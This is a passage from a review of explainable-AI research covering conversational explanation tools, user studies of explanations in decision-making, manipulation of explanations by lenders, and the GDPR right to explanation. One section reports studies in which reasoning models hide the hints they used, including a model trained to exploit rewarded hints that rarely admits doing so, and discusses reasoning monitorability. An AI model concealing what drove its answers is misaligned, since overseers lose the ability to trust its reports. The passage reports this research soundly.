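Glass-Box handles a few kinds of question about one decision tree. TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, introduced, answers a much wider range about any classifier that works on tables of data. A user might ask a diabetes model what it predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The system answers in three steps:

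1. A language model translates the question into a command in a small programming language. The command selects patients over 30, runs the classifier, adds 10 to their BMI and runs it again.
2. Ordinary code carries out the command.
3. The system puts the results into a prewritten sentence. In this case, the share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

The user can then ask "So how important is BMI for these people?", and the system looks back through the conversation to find out who "these people" are. The language model only translates, so it cannot invent a reason. Slack and colleagues chose prewritten sentences over free text to prevent such inventions.

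The language model can translate a user's question into the wrong command. In tests on three datasets, the best model produced exactly the right command for between 64% and 77% of questions, but only between 24% and 51% when the questions required combinations of operations it hadn't seen in training. The system blocks commands that break the rules of its command language, but a valid command can still answer a different question from the one the user asked. The reply repeats the group and the change the system used, which helps the user notice the mistake. Today's language models are much more capable than those of 2022 and should translate better.

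Even a perfect translation leaves the question of what the code computes. When a user asks which features mattered, TalkToModel runs LIME with four neighbourhood widths and a version of SHAP, and picks the explanation that does best on a test. The test adds small random changes to the features ranked as important and measures how much the prediction moves:

$$\text{Fudge}(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\bigr|$$

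The symbol *m* marks the features to disturb, and εₙ is the *n*th set of random changes. The system adds up the results for the top feature, the top two, and so on, up to half the features. A good ranking puts the features with the greatest effect first, so it gets a high total.

This is a sensible way to choose a ranking, but it ignores whether a feature raises or lowers the output. The system ranks features by the size of their attributions and measures only the size of the change in output, so an explanation with every sign reversed would get the same score. If savings behaved as in model B, where saving more lowers the applicant's score, LIME could give savings a negative value and SHAP a positive one. Both could rank savings first, and the test would give LIME no credit for getting the sign right. A conversation makes the attribution easier to obtain, but the attribution is still only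 as faithful as the method the system calls.

The system also doesn't account for how one feature affects another. When it adds 10 to a patient's BMI, it leaves her blood glucose unchanged, although a real patient's glucose might rise too. A user who asks "what would happen" therefore learns only how the classifier responds to an edited table.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard that offered similar functions. Forty-five healthcare workers used both to answer questions about the diabetes model. They got 92% of the questions they completed right with TalkToModel and 66% with the dashboard, and took about half as long per question with TalkToModel. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, so participants could answer correctly by reading off what the system had computed. This is good evidence that conversation makes the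 tools easier to use, but not that it helps people make better decisions.

The system's language covers 30 of 31 standard questions that other researchers compiled from interviews with designers of AI products. Slack and colleagues left out social questions, such as what happened to other people who used the model. The salespeople in Ehsan's study found answers to similar questions most helpful.

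### When a language model explains itself

People now often ask a chatbot why it gave an answer instead of using a separate explanation tool. No step computes the chatbot's reply from a record of how the model reached its answer, although the reply looks like an ideal interactive explanation because it is fluent and people can ask about any part of it. The model generates the explanation one word at a time, like any other text, having learned from a vast number of explanations that people wrote. It may draw on internal activity left over from the original answer, but nothing requires it to.

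In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not how it had reached the answer.

Most researchers can't trace a model's internal steps, but they can change something that influences its answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which studied models that write out their working before they answer. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If the hint made the model switch to A, an honest account of its reasoning should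 mention the professor.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in five of the six kinds of task it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Another 2025 study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used no planted hints. Iván Arcuschin and his co-authors gave models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models argued for "yes" both times, which suggests that the answer came first and the reasons were produced to fit it. This happened with 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

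The same Claude model therefore did badly on one test and almost perfectly on the other. The tests measure different failures: an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete, while a model that argues for two incompatible answers has made at least one bad argument. Neither figure is a general rate of unfaithfulness, and a model that passed both tests could still leave out an influence that neither test covered.

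Written reasoning may also be more informative when the problem is harder. A model can follow a professor's tip without writing anything down, but if it must work through several steps to use a hint, it usually has to write them out. In a 2025 study, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use and found that the models then nearly always revealed them. Such reasoning can help people monitor models for misbehaviour, even if it doesn't reliably explain why a model gave its answer. Later models are not necessarily easier to monitor, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

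### Do models know their own internal states?

A model could explain itself reliably if it had some access to what happens inside it. The best evidence that models sometimes have this access comes from experiments in which researchers set a model's internal state and then ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this activity to the model's own during an unrelated conversation, a technique related to activation patching, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought.

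Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, and almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. Guessing can't easily explain this, because the model detected the added concept before it had written anything that could have revealed it. But an applicant couldn't rely on an explanation from a model that usually missed the concept.

Dillon Plunkett and his co-authors tested something closer to a loan decision. They trained models from the GPT-4o family to choose between options according to random weights, such as how much natural light in a flat should count against quiet surroundings, and then asked the models to state those weights. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have taken the answers from what people usually prefer. The stated weights matched the real ones better than chance, and training the models to report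 some of their weights correctly improved their reports about new kinds of choice.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, reports contrary evidence. The researchers asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched those of a very similar model. The answers did not, so the apparent self-knowledge was knowledge of English that similar models shared.

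These results are compatible, since a model may have access to some of its states but not others. They give a bank no reason to accept a language model's account of its own loan decisions without testing it. The bank could change an applicant's address, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the address. A language model can explain decisions much more reliably if a separate formula makes them, because it can pass the applicant's question to code that runs the formula and report the result. Slack and colleagues suggested letting the language model write such replies in its own words, which would make them more natural but bring back the risk of invented reasons.

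### The scorecard of 34 systems

In *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), Robert Hoffman and his co-authors rated 34 XAI systems on a seven-level scale, which they based on psychological theory and discussions with developers. Three of them read papers about the systems and gave each system the highest level that any part of its explanation reached. Afroogh and colleagues cite the study as evidence that interactive explanations help people most and that developers use them least, but it did not measure how much any explanation helped people.

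| Level | What the explanation offers | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Features the system looked at | 9 |
| 2 | Examples it got right | 3 |
| 3 | Examples it got wrong | 2 |
| 4 | Its rules for deciding | 6 |
| 5 | Reasons for its mistakes | 0 |
| 6 | A way to explore how changes affect the output | 12 |
| 7 | Feedback through which both user and system adapt | 2 |

Interactive adaptation ranks highest on theoretical grounds. Hoffman and his co-authors leave it to future experiments to test whether higher-level explanations improve users' understanding. Of the 165 reports they started with, only 11 described experiments with human participants.

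Level 6 was the most common score, level 7 was rare, and no system scored 5, so the scores don't show that developers use interaction least. The paper's conclusion mentions 11 systems at the top two levels, but the individual scores put 14 there. Some level 6 systems only present counterfactuals that the program chose, and users can't ask for others.

The boundary between the top levels is also hard to draw. Two image-search systems let users mark results as right or wrong, and their descriptions are almost identical, but one got a 6 and the other a 7. The first two raters initially agreed on only about half the systems, and the team reached full agreement by discussing the cases and revising the definitions. That is a reasonable way to develop a scale, but the scale still needs a test in which people receive explanations from different levels, to find out which ones help.

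## Do people decide better with causal, contextual or interactive explanations?

Suppose a loan officer at the bank reads each application, sees what the model recommends, and makes the decision herself. On Hoffman's scale, an interactive explanation should help her more than a list of features. Only an experiment can show whether it does, and the result depends on what the experimenter measures.

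### Liking, understanding and deciding

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure, because an experimenter can ask the loan officer whether she found the explanation useful. Asking how well she thinks she understands the model measures felt understanding. Measuring tested understanding requires questions with right answers, such as what the model would decide about a new applicant. She could score well on all three measures and still lend to the wrong people, so the experimenter also has to check her decisions.

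Even the accuracy of her decisions can mislead. Suppose she decides ten cases and the model is right about seven. If she always follows it, she gets seven right. If she follows it in five of the seven cases where it is right and overrules it in two of the three where it is wrong, she also gets seven right. If an explanation led her to switch from the second pattern to the first, her accuracy would stay the same, but she would accept three wrong recommendations instead of one.

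Some experimenters therefore ask people to decide alone first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. This gives two separate measures:

$$\text{acceptance of good advice}=\frac{\text{times she switched to the correct advice}}{\text{times she began wrong and the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{resistance to bad advice}=\frac{\text{times she kept her correct answer}}{\text{times she began right and the advice was wrong}}$$

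An explanation that helps people tell a model's good advice from its bad advice should lead them to accept more of the good or reject more of the bad, without doing worse on the other. If it only makes the model more persuasive, they will accept more of both.

To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study needs to compare people who get advice with the explanation to people who get the same advice without it, or with a meaningless explanation as a placebo. If the comparison group gets no advice, the first group may do better simply because the advice is good.

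### What static explanations add

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested explanations against a placebo. They showed 796 online participants bar charts of the features that mattered most to two models of Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Both had to price New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer. The charts showed SHAP values to some participants, the weights of a ridge or lasso regression to others, and random numbers to the placebo group.

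| Explanation | Correct, 19 features | Correct, eight more features added |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With the larger set of features, people who saw the random numbers were right 60% of the time, even though the numbers contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants looked at the error displayed for each model and picked the lower one, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would give the right answer in six of the ten comparisons with the larger set and five of ten with the smaller. Without the placebo group, SHAP's 69.5% would have looked almost 20 points better than guessing, but it was 9 points better than random numbers. Ridge regression, which many people consider easy to interpret, did worse than random numbers on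 the larger set.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Some saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM or a similar method. Others saw something close to a placebo, heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. On photographs of everyday things, the real heatmaps were not significantly better than the others. On dog breeds, a rule that accepted the label whenever the classifier was confident enough was right 81% of the time. People did worse than this rule, whether or not they saw heatmaps.

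A harder test is whether explanations help people avoid a bad model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked about the likely causes. According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with those of a systematically biased model. The Hospitalist adds that 226 of them also received explanations and 231 did not. The explanations revealed the bias. For example, one described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* pointed to low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

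A summary of the trial by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports a gain of 4.4 points from the standard model with explanations and a loss of 11.3 points from the biased model. The published abstract gives the other two figures needed to compare the groups.

| Change from accuracy without AI | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
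| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. That difference could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but most of the drop remained even though the evidence of bias was on the screen.

Specialists reading scans with AI help show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when heatmaps were added to the predictions. Only the gain from the predictions was significant.

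These results fit a broader finding about people who work with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. This is a strict comparison, because AI can help a person a great deal and still leave her less accurate than the AI. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. In the published version, results did not differ significantly between experiments with explanations and those without.

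*AutoAnalysis* (2026) estimates a slightly larger shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations. It describes a meta-analysis in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the results and update the average with little human involvement. The confidence intervals of the newer and older estimates overlap, so the difference is weak evidence that the combinations have become worse.

### Causal wording

The causal proposal has had less direct testing than readers might expect from its name. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared two ways of wording the same reason for an app's judgement that someone was over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving. A causal explanation might be that a man was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach, and the counterfactual version that he would have been over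 the limit if he had drunk on an empty one.

In the first experiment, people rated the explanations of 16 decisions and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. Those who read counterfactuals rated them as more helpful but predicted no better. In the second, participants made their own decisions about the new cases, and those who had read counterfactuals were more accurate. Celar and Byrne theorize that a counterfactual makes people think of both what happened and what would have happened, while "because" initially makes them think only of what happened. That would explain the gain in the second experiment but not its absence in the first.

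Familiarity with the subject also affected how well people did. Other groups worked with an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, a subject most of them knew little about. When the apps' decisions were correct, people did better with the alcohol app than with the chemical app. In two further experiments the apps were wrong, and people did worse with the alcohol app than with the chemical one. This may be because their own beliefs about drinking agreed with the correct app and conflicted with the faulty one.

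None of this tests explanations based on a structural causal model. Both wordings cite the same fact without describing what else would change if the recipient acted on it. For the refused applicant, the important difference is between a letter that gives the required income as 100,000 and one that gives it as 85,000 if she keeps saving as she does now. An experimenter could send each letter to half of a group of applicants and ask what they would do next. The second letter gives better advice if the savings equation is right, but some readers may miss the condition about saving.

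### Context and several examples

Bove (2023), in her doctoral thesis *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, tested context more directly. She built an interface that explained the price of a car insurance policy to people without technical training. The basic version showed how much each feature had contributed to the price. Other versions added background about the model and about insurance, or let people explore the explanation through interaction and examples. She measured users' satisfaction and tested their understanding, and concluded that context and exploration made the explanations more intelligible.

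The 2022 conference paper on this 80-participant experiment makes more cautious claims. Context significantly improved satisfaction, but its effect on tested understanding fell just short of statistical significance. Exploration also improved satisfaction, and combining it with context brought no further gain.

Bove's second experiment, on a loan application, compared one counterfactual example with several. Its 112 participants were more satisfied with several examples and also understood them better. This could help the refused applicant, who would learn from a single example that she needs 30,000 in savings but might not realise that a higher income would also do. Bove also added tools for comparing the examples and thought they showed promise for improving satisfaction.

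She tested whether people understood what an explanation covered, how features affected the result and whether the explanation applied beyond the case at hand. People need to understand these things before they can use an explanation, but nobody in the experiments had to act on one or decide whether to overrule the model.

### Better understanding, same decisions

People also do well on tests of understanding when they are given interactive explanations. The clearest result comes from *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), in which Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked 199 people online to learn how an algorithm decided university admissions. People who could change an applicant's details and see the result understood the algorithm better than those who read a static explanation, but they took longer and didn't trust the algorithm any more.

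People who understand a model better should be more likely to notice its mistakes. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, using predictions of whether defendants would break the terms of their release or reoffend, and predictions of people's professions from their biographies. Some participants saw static colours marking the features that counted for or against a prediction. Others could also change a defendant's age or record, or delete words from a biography, and see what the model would then predict.

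People were no more accurate with interactive explanations than with static ones in any of the tasks, and the interactive explanations didn't reduce their agreement with wrong predictions. People still found the interactive explanations more useful in the two tasks about defendants.

Liu and colleagues looked for a reason by asking participants which features had influenced them most. In one of the two tasks about defendants, people with interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often and prior convictions less often, although prior convictions predicted the outcome better. In the other, they named race and sex more often, which was only partly a mistake because race was among the strongest predictors in those records. The interactive controls may have led people to test what they already suspected. One participant in the pilot study complained of knowing how the controls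 worked but not what to do with them.

The experiment also included cases unlike the model's training data, where the model was less accurate. For example, in one task it was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over and then tested on younger ones. In that task, people agreed with its wrong predictions less often when the defendants were young, so they provided some check on the model, but interaction didn't strengthen that check.

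### A conversation about loans

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) put 306 people in the loan officer's position. Each person judged ten loan applications, first alone and then after seeing advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. The first group got only the advice. The second also had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including SHAP, a counterfactual explanation and a way to try different figures. The third group used the same tools through a scripted chatbot, and the fourth had a chatbot that also drew attention to the features each person had considered most important. The fifth group could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 anything they liked.

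| Group | Accuracy | Acceptance of good advice | Resistance to bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot that used people's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but accuracy alone would have hidden how explanations changed people's responses to advice. When people started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, they kept their answer more than half the time without explanations, but gave it up almost nine times out of ten with the GPT-4 assistant. Every kind of explanation significantly lowered resistance to wrong advice, and only the scripted chatbot significantly raised acceptance of good advice.

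The resistance figures are rough because the model was wrong about only three of the ten applications, and a case counted only if the person started with the right answer. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the other four. Still, the gap between 57% and 11% is very large, and resistance was much lower in the other explanation groups too.

The GPT-4 group also scored worst on a test of understanding, which compared the three features each person named as most important with SHAP's ranking. The test shares SHAP's weaknesses, but every group took the same test. People who felt they understood the model better tended to rely on it too much. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", where people think they understand something more deeply than they do. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the finding is a correlation, and people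 inclined to trust the model from the start may have both rated it higher and followed it more.

A model newer than GPT-4 would probably answer questions about the loan model more accurately, but it could also be more convincing when the loan model is wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Both gave readers something to check, unlike a fluent, consistent explanation of a wrong answer.

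### Where the experiments agree

| Experiment | Participants and task | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celar and Byrne, first experiment | 177 people predicting an app's decisions | Counterfactual or "because" wording | Counterfactuals rated more helpful, predictions no better |
| Bove, insurance | 80 lay people reading about a price | Context and exploration added or not | More satisfaction, no clear gain in tested understanding |
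| Bove, loan | 112 lay people reading about a refusal | Several counterfactuals or one | More satisfaction and better tested understanding |
| Cheng and colleagues | 199 people learning an admissions algorithm | Interactive or static | Better tested understanding, more time, same trust |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,296 people for each of three prediction tasks | Interactive or static | Same accuracy and overreliance, rated more useful in two tasks |
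| He and colleagues | 306 people judging loan applications | Four interactive interfaces or advice only | Same accuracy, less resistance to bad advice |

The most consistent result is that people like the richer explanations more. In some experiments people also did better on tests of understanding, but these were lay people learning about a model without having to decide whether to trust it. When the model gave people wrong advice about a decision, interactive explanations didn't protect them from it. Whether better understanding improves decisions is still open, because no experiment in the table measured how well people understood a model and then followed the same people through decisions where understanding it better could have changed the outcome.

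### Making people think first

One possible reason for these results is that people decide how much to follow a model based on their general impression of its quality, rather than using explanations to check each recommendation. A detailed explanation may improve that impression. If so, designers should change when and how people see the advice.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before they accept advice, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one design they had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, in another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. People who used these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and explanation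 immediately.

But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. So a company that chose interfaces by asking users which they preferred would tend to discard the ones that protected them. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and those who don't may need protection most.

Deciding before seeing the model's advice is not enough to keep people from giving up correct answers. Everyone in the loan experiment by He and colleagues judged the application first, and people with explanations still abandoned most of their correct answers when the model disagreed. Because every group decided first, the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without that step. The chatbot that asked people to consider their own reasons, a similar approach, made no significant difference.

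The effort needed to check an AI's answer also affects whether explanations help. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), asked people to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Across five experiments with 731 participants, overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how easily people could use the explanation to check the answer, and how much they could earn by being right. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was simple. A loan decision is harder to check this way. The officer can verify that a score is below the threshold, but she can't tell from an explanation whether the applicant will repay.

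### Are short online tasks a fair test?

Defenders of richer explanations can object that these experiments give the explanations little chance to help. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the typical participant finished in under ten minutes, including training. Without help, participants were right about 60% of the time on familiar kinds of defendant, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who knows so little about reoffending has few grounds for rejecting a wrong prediction, however well the system explains it. Also, nobody lost a loan or their freedom because of a participant's mistake, and the maze experiments suggest that people check more carefully when they have more to gain.

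Dinu and colleagues similarly say that their own study measured only whether a novice could tell which of two models was more accurate.

The objection is much weaker for static explanations, which helped the clinicians and neurosurgeons little even though they knew their subjects well. It is stronger for interactive explanations, which those trials didn't include. An experienced loan officer who used the same tool every day for a year might learn which questions expose its mistakes. The clinicians also worked from written cases, so even that trial doesn't show how they would treat patients in person.

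Expert participants don't guarantee a useful experiment either. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* used real hospital cases and ten experienced clinicians, but it collected only their opinions of explanations, so it doesn't show whether their decisions would improve. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* measured decisions but included only correct advice, so a system that persuaded people to accept everything would get a perfect score. The review of medical imaging rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

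The case for contextual explanation is also a reason to doubt that the loan experiment's results apply to applicants. Nyrup and Robinson argue that the value of an explanation depends on its audience and purpose, and the participants acted as lenders, who have to decide whether to follow the model. A refused applicant can't overrule the model and needs to know what to do next. Bove's loan experiment is closer to the applicant's situation, but it didn't ask participants to carry out a plan and apply again.

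The objection that such experiments are too artificial also applies to the evidence that interaction works, because Cheng and Bove studied lay people in short sessions too. A better test for lenders would give experienced officers their usual kind of cases, include some that the model is known to get wrong, and compare each explanation with the same advice without an explanation over several weeks. For applicants, a bank could randomly vary the explanation in its refusal letters and record who later qualifies for a loan.

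## Can an explanation be relied on when the explainer has an interest in the outcome?

The refused applicant may want more than advice for next time. If she suspects that the bank treats women or people from her district unfairly, she may complain to a regulator or sue, and the bank's explanation would be part of her evidence. But the bank chose the model and the method that explains it, and it knows that a careless sentence could make it lose a lawsuit.

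*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a context adversarial when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. Its examples include loans, university admissions, job applications and bail. In a cooperative context, both sides want the same thing. For example, a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, and an engineer looking for a bug has no reason to mislead herself. Many papers on XAI methods assume cooperation, while legal discussions of explanation mostly concern disputes.

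Bordt and colleagues point out that we trust a human expert's explanation partly because we can test what she says, and partly because she expects to deal with us again and would lose our trust if she misled us. People often hope that a machine's explanation will build trust in the same way, but a refused applicant may get a single letter with no way to test what it says.

The bank's interests only partly conflict with the applicant's. It wants good customers, so it has some reason to tell her truthfully how to qualify, but much less reason to tell her anything that suggests discrimination.

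### Many true explanations to choose from

A bank can mislead an applicant without writing anything false. Suppose the women who apply earn less on average than the men, so the bank's lawyers would rather not draw attention to income. A feature attribution compares the applicant with a reference, and the bank can choose any approved customer as the reference. If it chooses one with the same income as the applicant, the attribution will not show income as a reason for the decision.

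| Approved customer used as the reference | Shortfall due to income | Shortfall due to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income 75,000, savings 30,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Income 80,000, savings 30,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Income 100,000, savings 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 |

If the bank uses the customer in the top row as its reference, it can report that income contributed nothing to the shortfall. The arithmetic is correct in every row. Bordt and colleagues constructed a similar case with two groups of people, who could be men and women applying for credit. When they changed the reference from one group to the whole population, almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to another.

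The provider also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain a model's prediction of whether one person earned more than $50,000 a year. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to capital gains. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, so a bank with such a model could choose which one to send.

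Choosing a different model changes the explanations too, even if the two models are about equally accurate. Two models of the German records classified 76% and 74% of test cases correctly. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the more accurate model also worked for the other. In a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

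Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated black-box model has no single true reason for a decision, and that post-hoc explanations therefore can't serve their legal purpose in a dispute. This goes a little too far, because having many explanations doesn't make any of them false. If the bank tells the applicant that savings of 30,000 would have been enough, she can rely on this even if the bank picked that explanation for its own convenience. But she would be wrong to infer that nothing else mattered. An explanation of the model the bank used also isn't arbitrary just because the bank could have used another model. The experiments show what a lender could do, but they don't measure how often lenders do it.

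A regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference. The choice of model would be much harder to police. An examiner would struggle to show that a bank had acted improperly by choosing one accurate model over another that would have produced a more revealing explanation.

### Manipulated explanations

Besides selecting a convenient explanation, a dishonest provider can tamper with the model to produce the explanation it wants. Bordt and colleagues cite Dylan Slack and others, who manipulated LIME and SHAP explanations and later counterfactual explanations. They also cite Anders and others, who manipulated gradient-based explanations by adding variables to the dataset.

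LIME and SHAP depend partly on how the model responds to unrealistic inputs, and a developer can change those responses without changing the model's decisions about real people. For example, a model could refuse real applicants from one district but ignore the district whenever an input looked artificial, and LIME and SHAP would then give the district little weight. Counterfactual explanations are also found by testing altered inputs, so whoever trains the model can influence them too.

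Because the tampering is in the model, an examiner who ran her own unaltered copy of LIME could get the same misleading chart. She needs to test the model on realistic applicants and look at its decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue more generally that an examiner can't check whether an explanation relates to the model unless she can query the model. If she can, they advise her to ignore the bank's explanations and test directly for discrimination, for instance by comparing how often the model approves different groups in a dataset she has chosen.

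Answers to queries may also be unreliable, because the bank computes them in private and could use a less objectionable program than the one it uses on customers. Comparing the answers with records of past decisions would help expose this. With the source code and training data, an examiner could rule out tampering with the explanation method, but Bordt and colleagues warn that checking a system built by a large team may take more staff and money than she has.

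Their argument shows that an examiner doesn't need the bank's explanation. It is less convincing in the case of the applicant, who can't query the model and still needs to know what to change.

### Do causes, context and dialogue help?

An examiner can test a causal claim about the model by running the model. Advice about income is harder to check because it depends on the savings equation, which the bank chooses. If the bank assumes the applicant saves 30 cents of each extra dollar, she needs to earn $10,000 more. At 10 cents she would need about $16,700 more, and at 50 cents about $7,100.

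A bank that wanted to sound encouraging could assume 50 cents. If the true figure is 30, she would earn the extra 7,100, score about 217,900 and be refused again. The bank could remove this risk by promising to lend to her once she reaches the stated income, provided nothing else about her application gets worse. It would then have a reason to avoid careless assumptions, because it would bear their cost.

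Fitting the explanation to its context gives the bank more discretion, because the bank has to interpret what the applicant is asking. Suppose she asks why it refused her but lent to her neighbour. The bank could treat this as a question about her application alone and reply that her score was too low, which is true but doesn't explain why her neighbour got a loan. It would have less discretion if she could specify the comparison and the bank had to address it.

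Dialogue does the most to limit the bank's freedom to choose which explanation to give. A system like Glass-Box would let the applicant ask for a counterfactual in which her savings stay the same, and she would learn about the role of income, which the letter left out. But the bank would design the system and decide how many questions to allow. A limit that keeps applicants from reconstructing the bank's model could also protect the bank from awkward questions.

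If a language model writes the replies, the applicant also has to resist being persuaded by fluent writing. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people with a GPT-4 assistant usually gave up correct answers when the model's advice was wrong. But they were playing lenders and the assistant had no stake in the decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bank's chatbot would talk applicants out of justified complaints. A regulator would have good reason to test for this before accepting a chatbot as an explanation.

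### The right to an explanation in European law

If the bank operates in the European Union, it has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

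Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, but it is part of the preamble and doesn't bind in the way the articles do. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation and that the EU's highest court would have to settle how far its provisions went.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), settled much of the dispute. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency objected that the logic was a trade secret and told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about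 her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient.

The score the agency sent CK showed very good credit standing, which made matters worse. The Vienna court that had to enforce the earlier decision saw clear signs that the agency's information was false and asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

The Court held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and show them which of their data the system used. A complex mathematical formula does not meet that standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The complexity of the system does not remove the duty to explain. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different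 result. If the real profiling differed from the score that CK received, the agency would also have to explain the difference.

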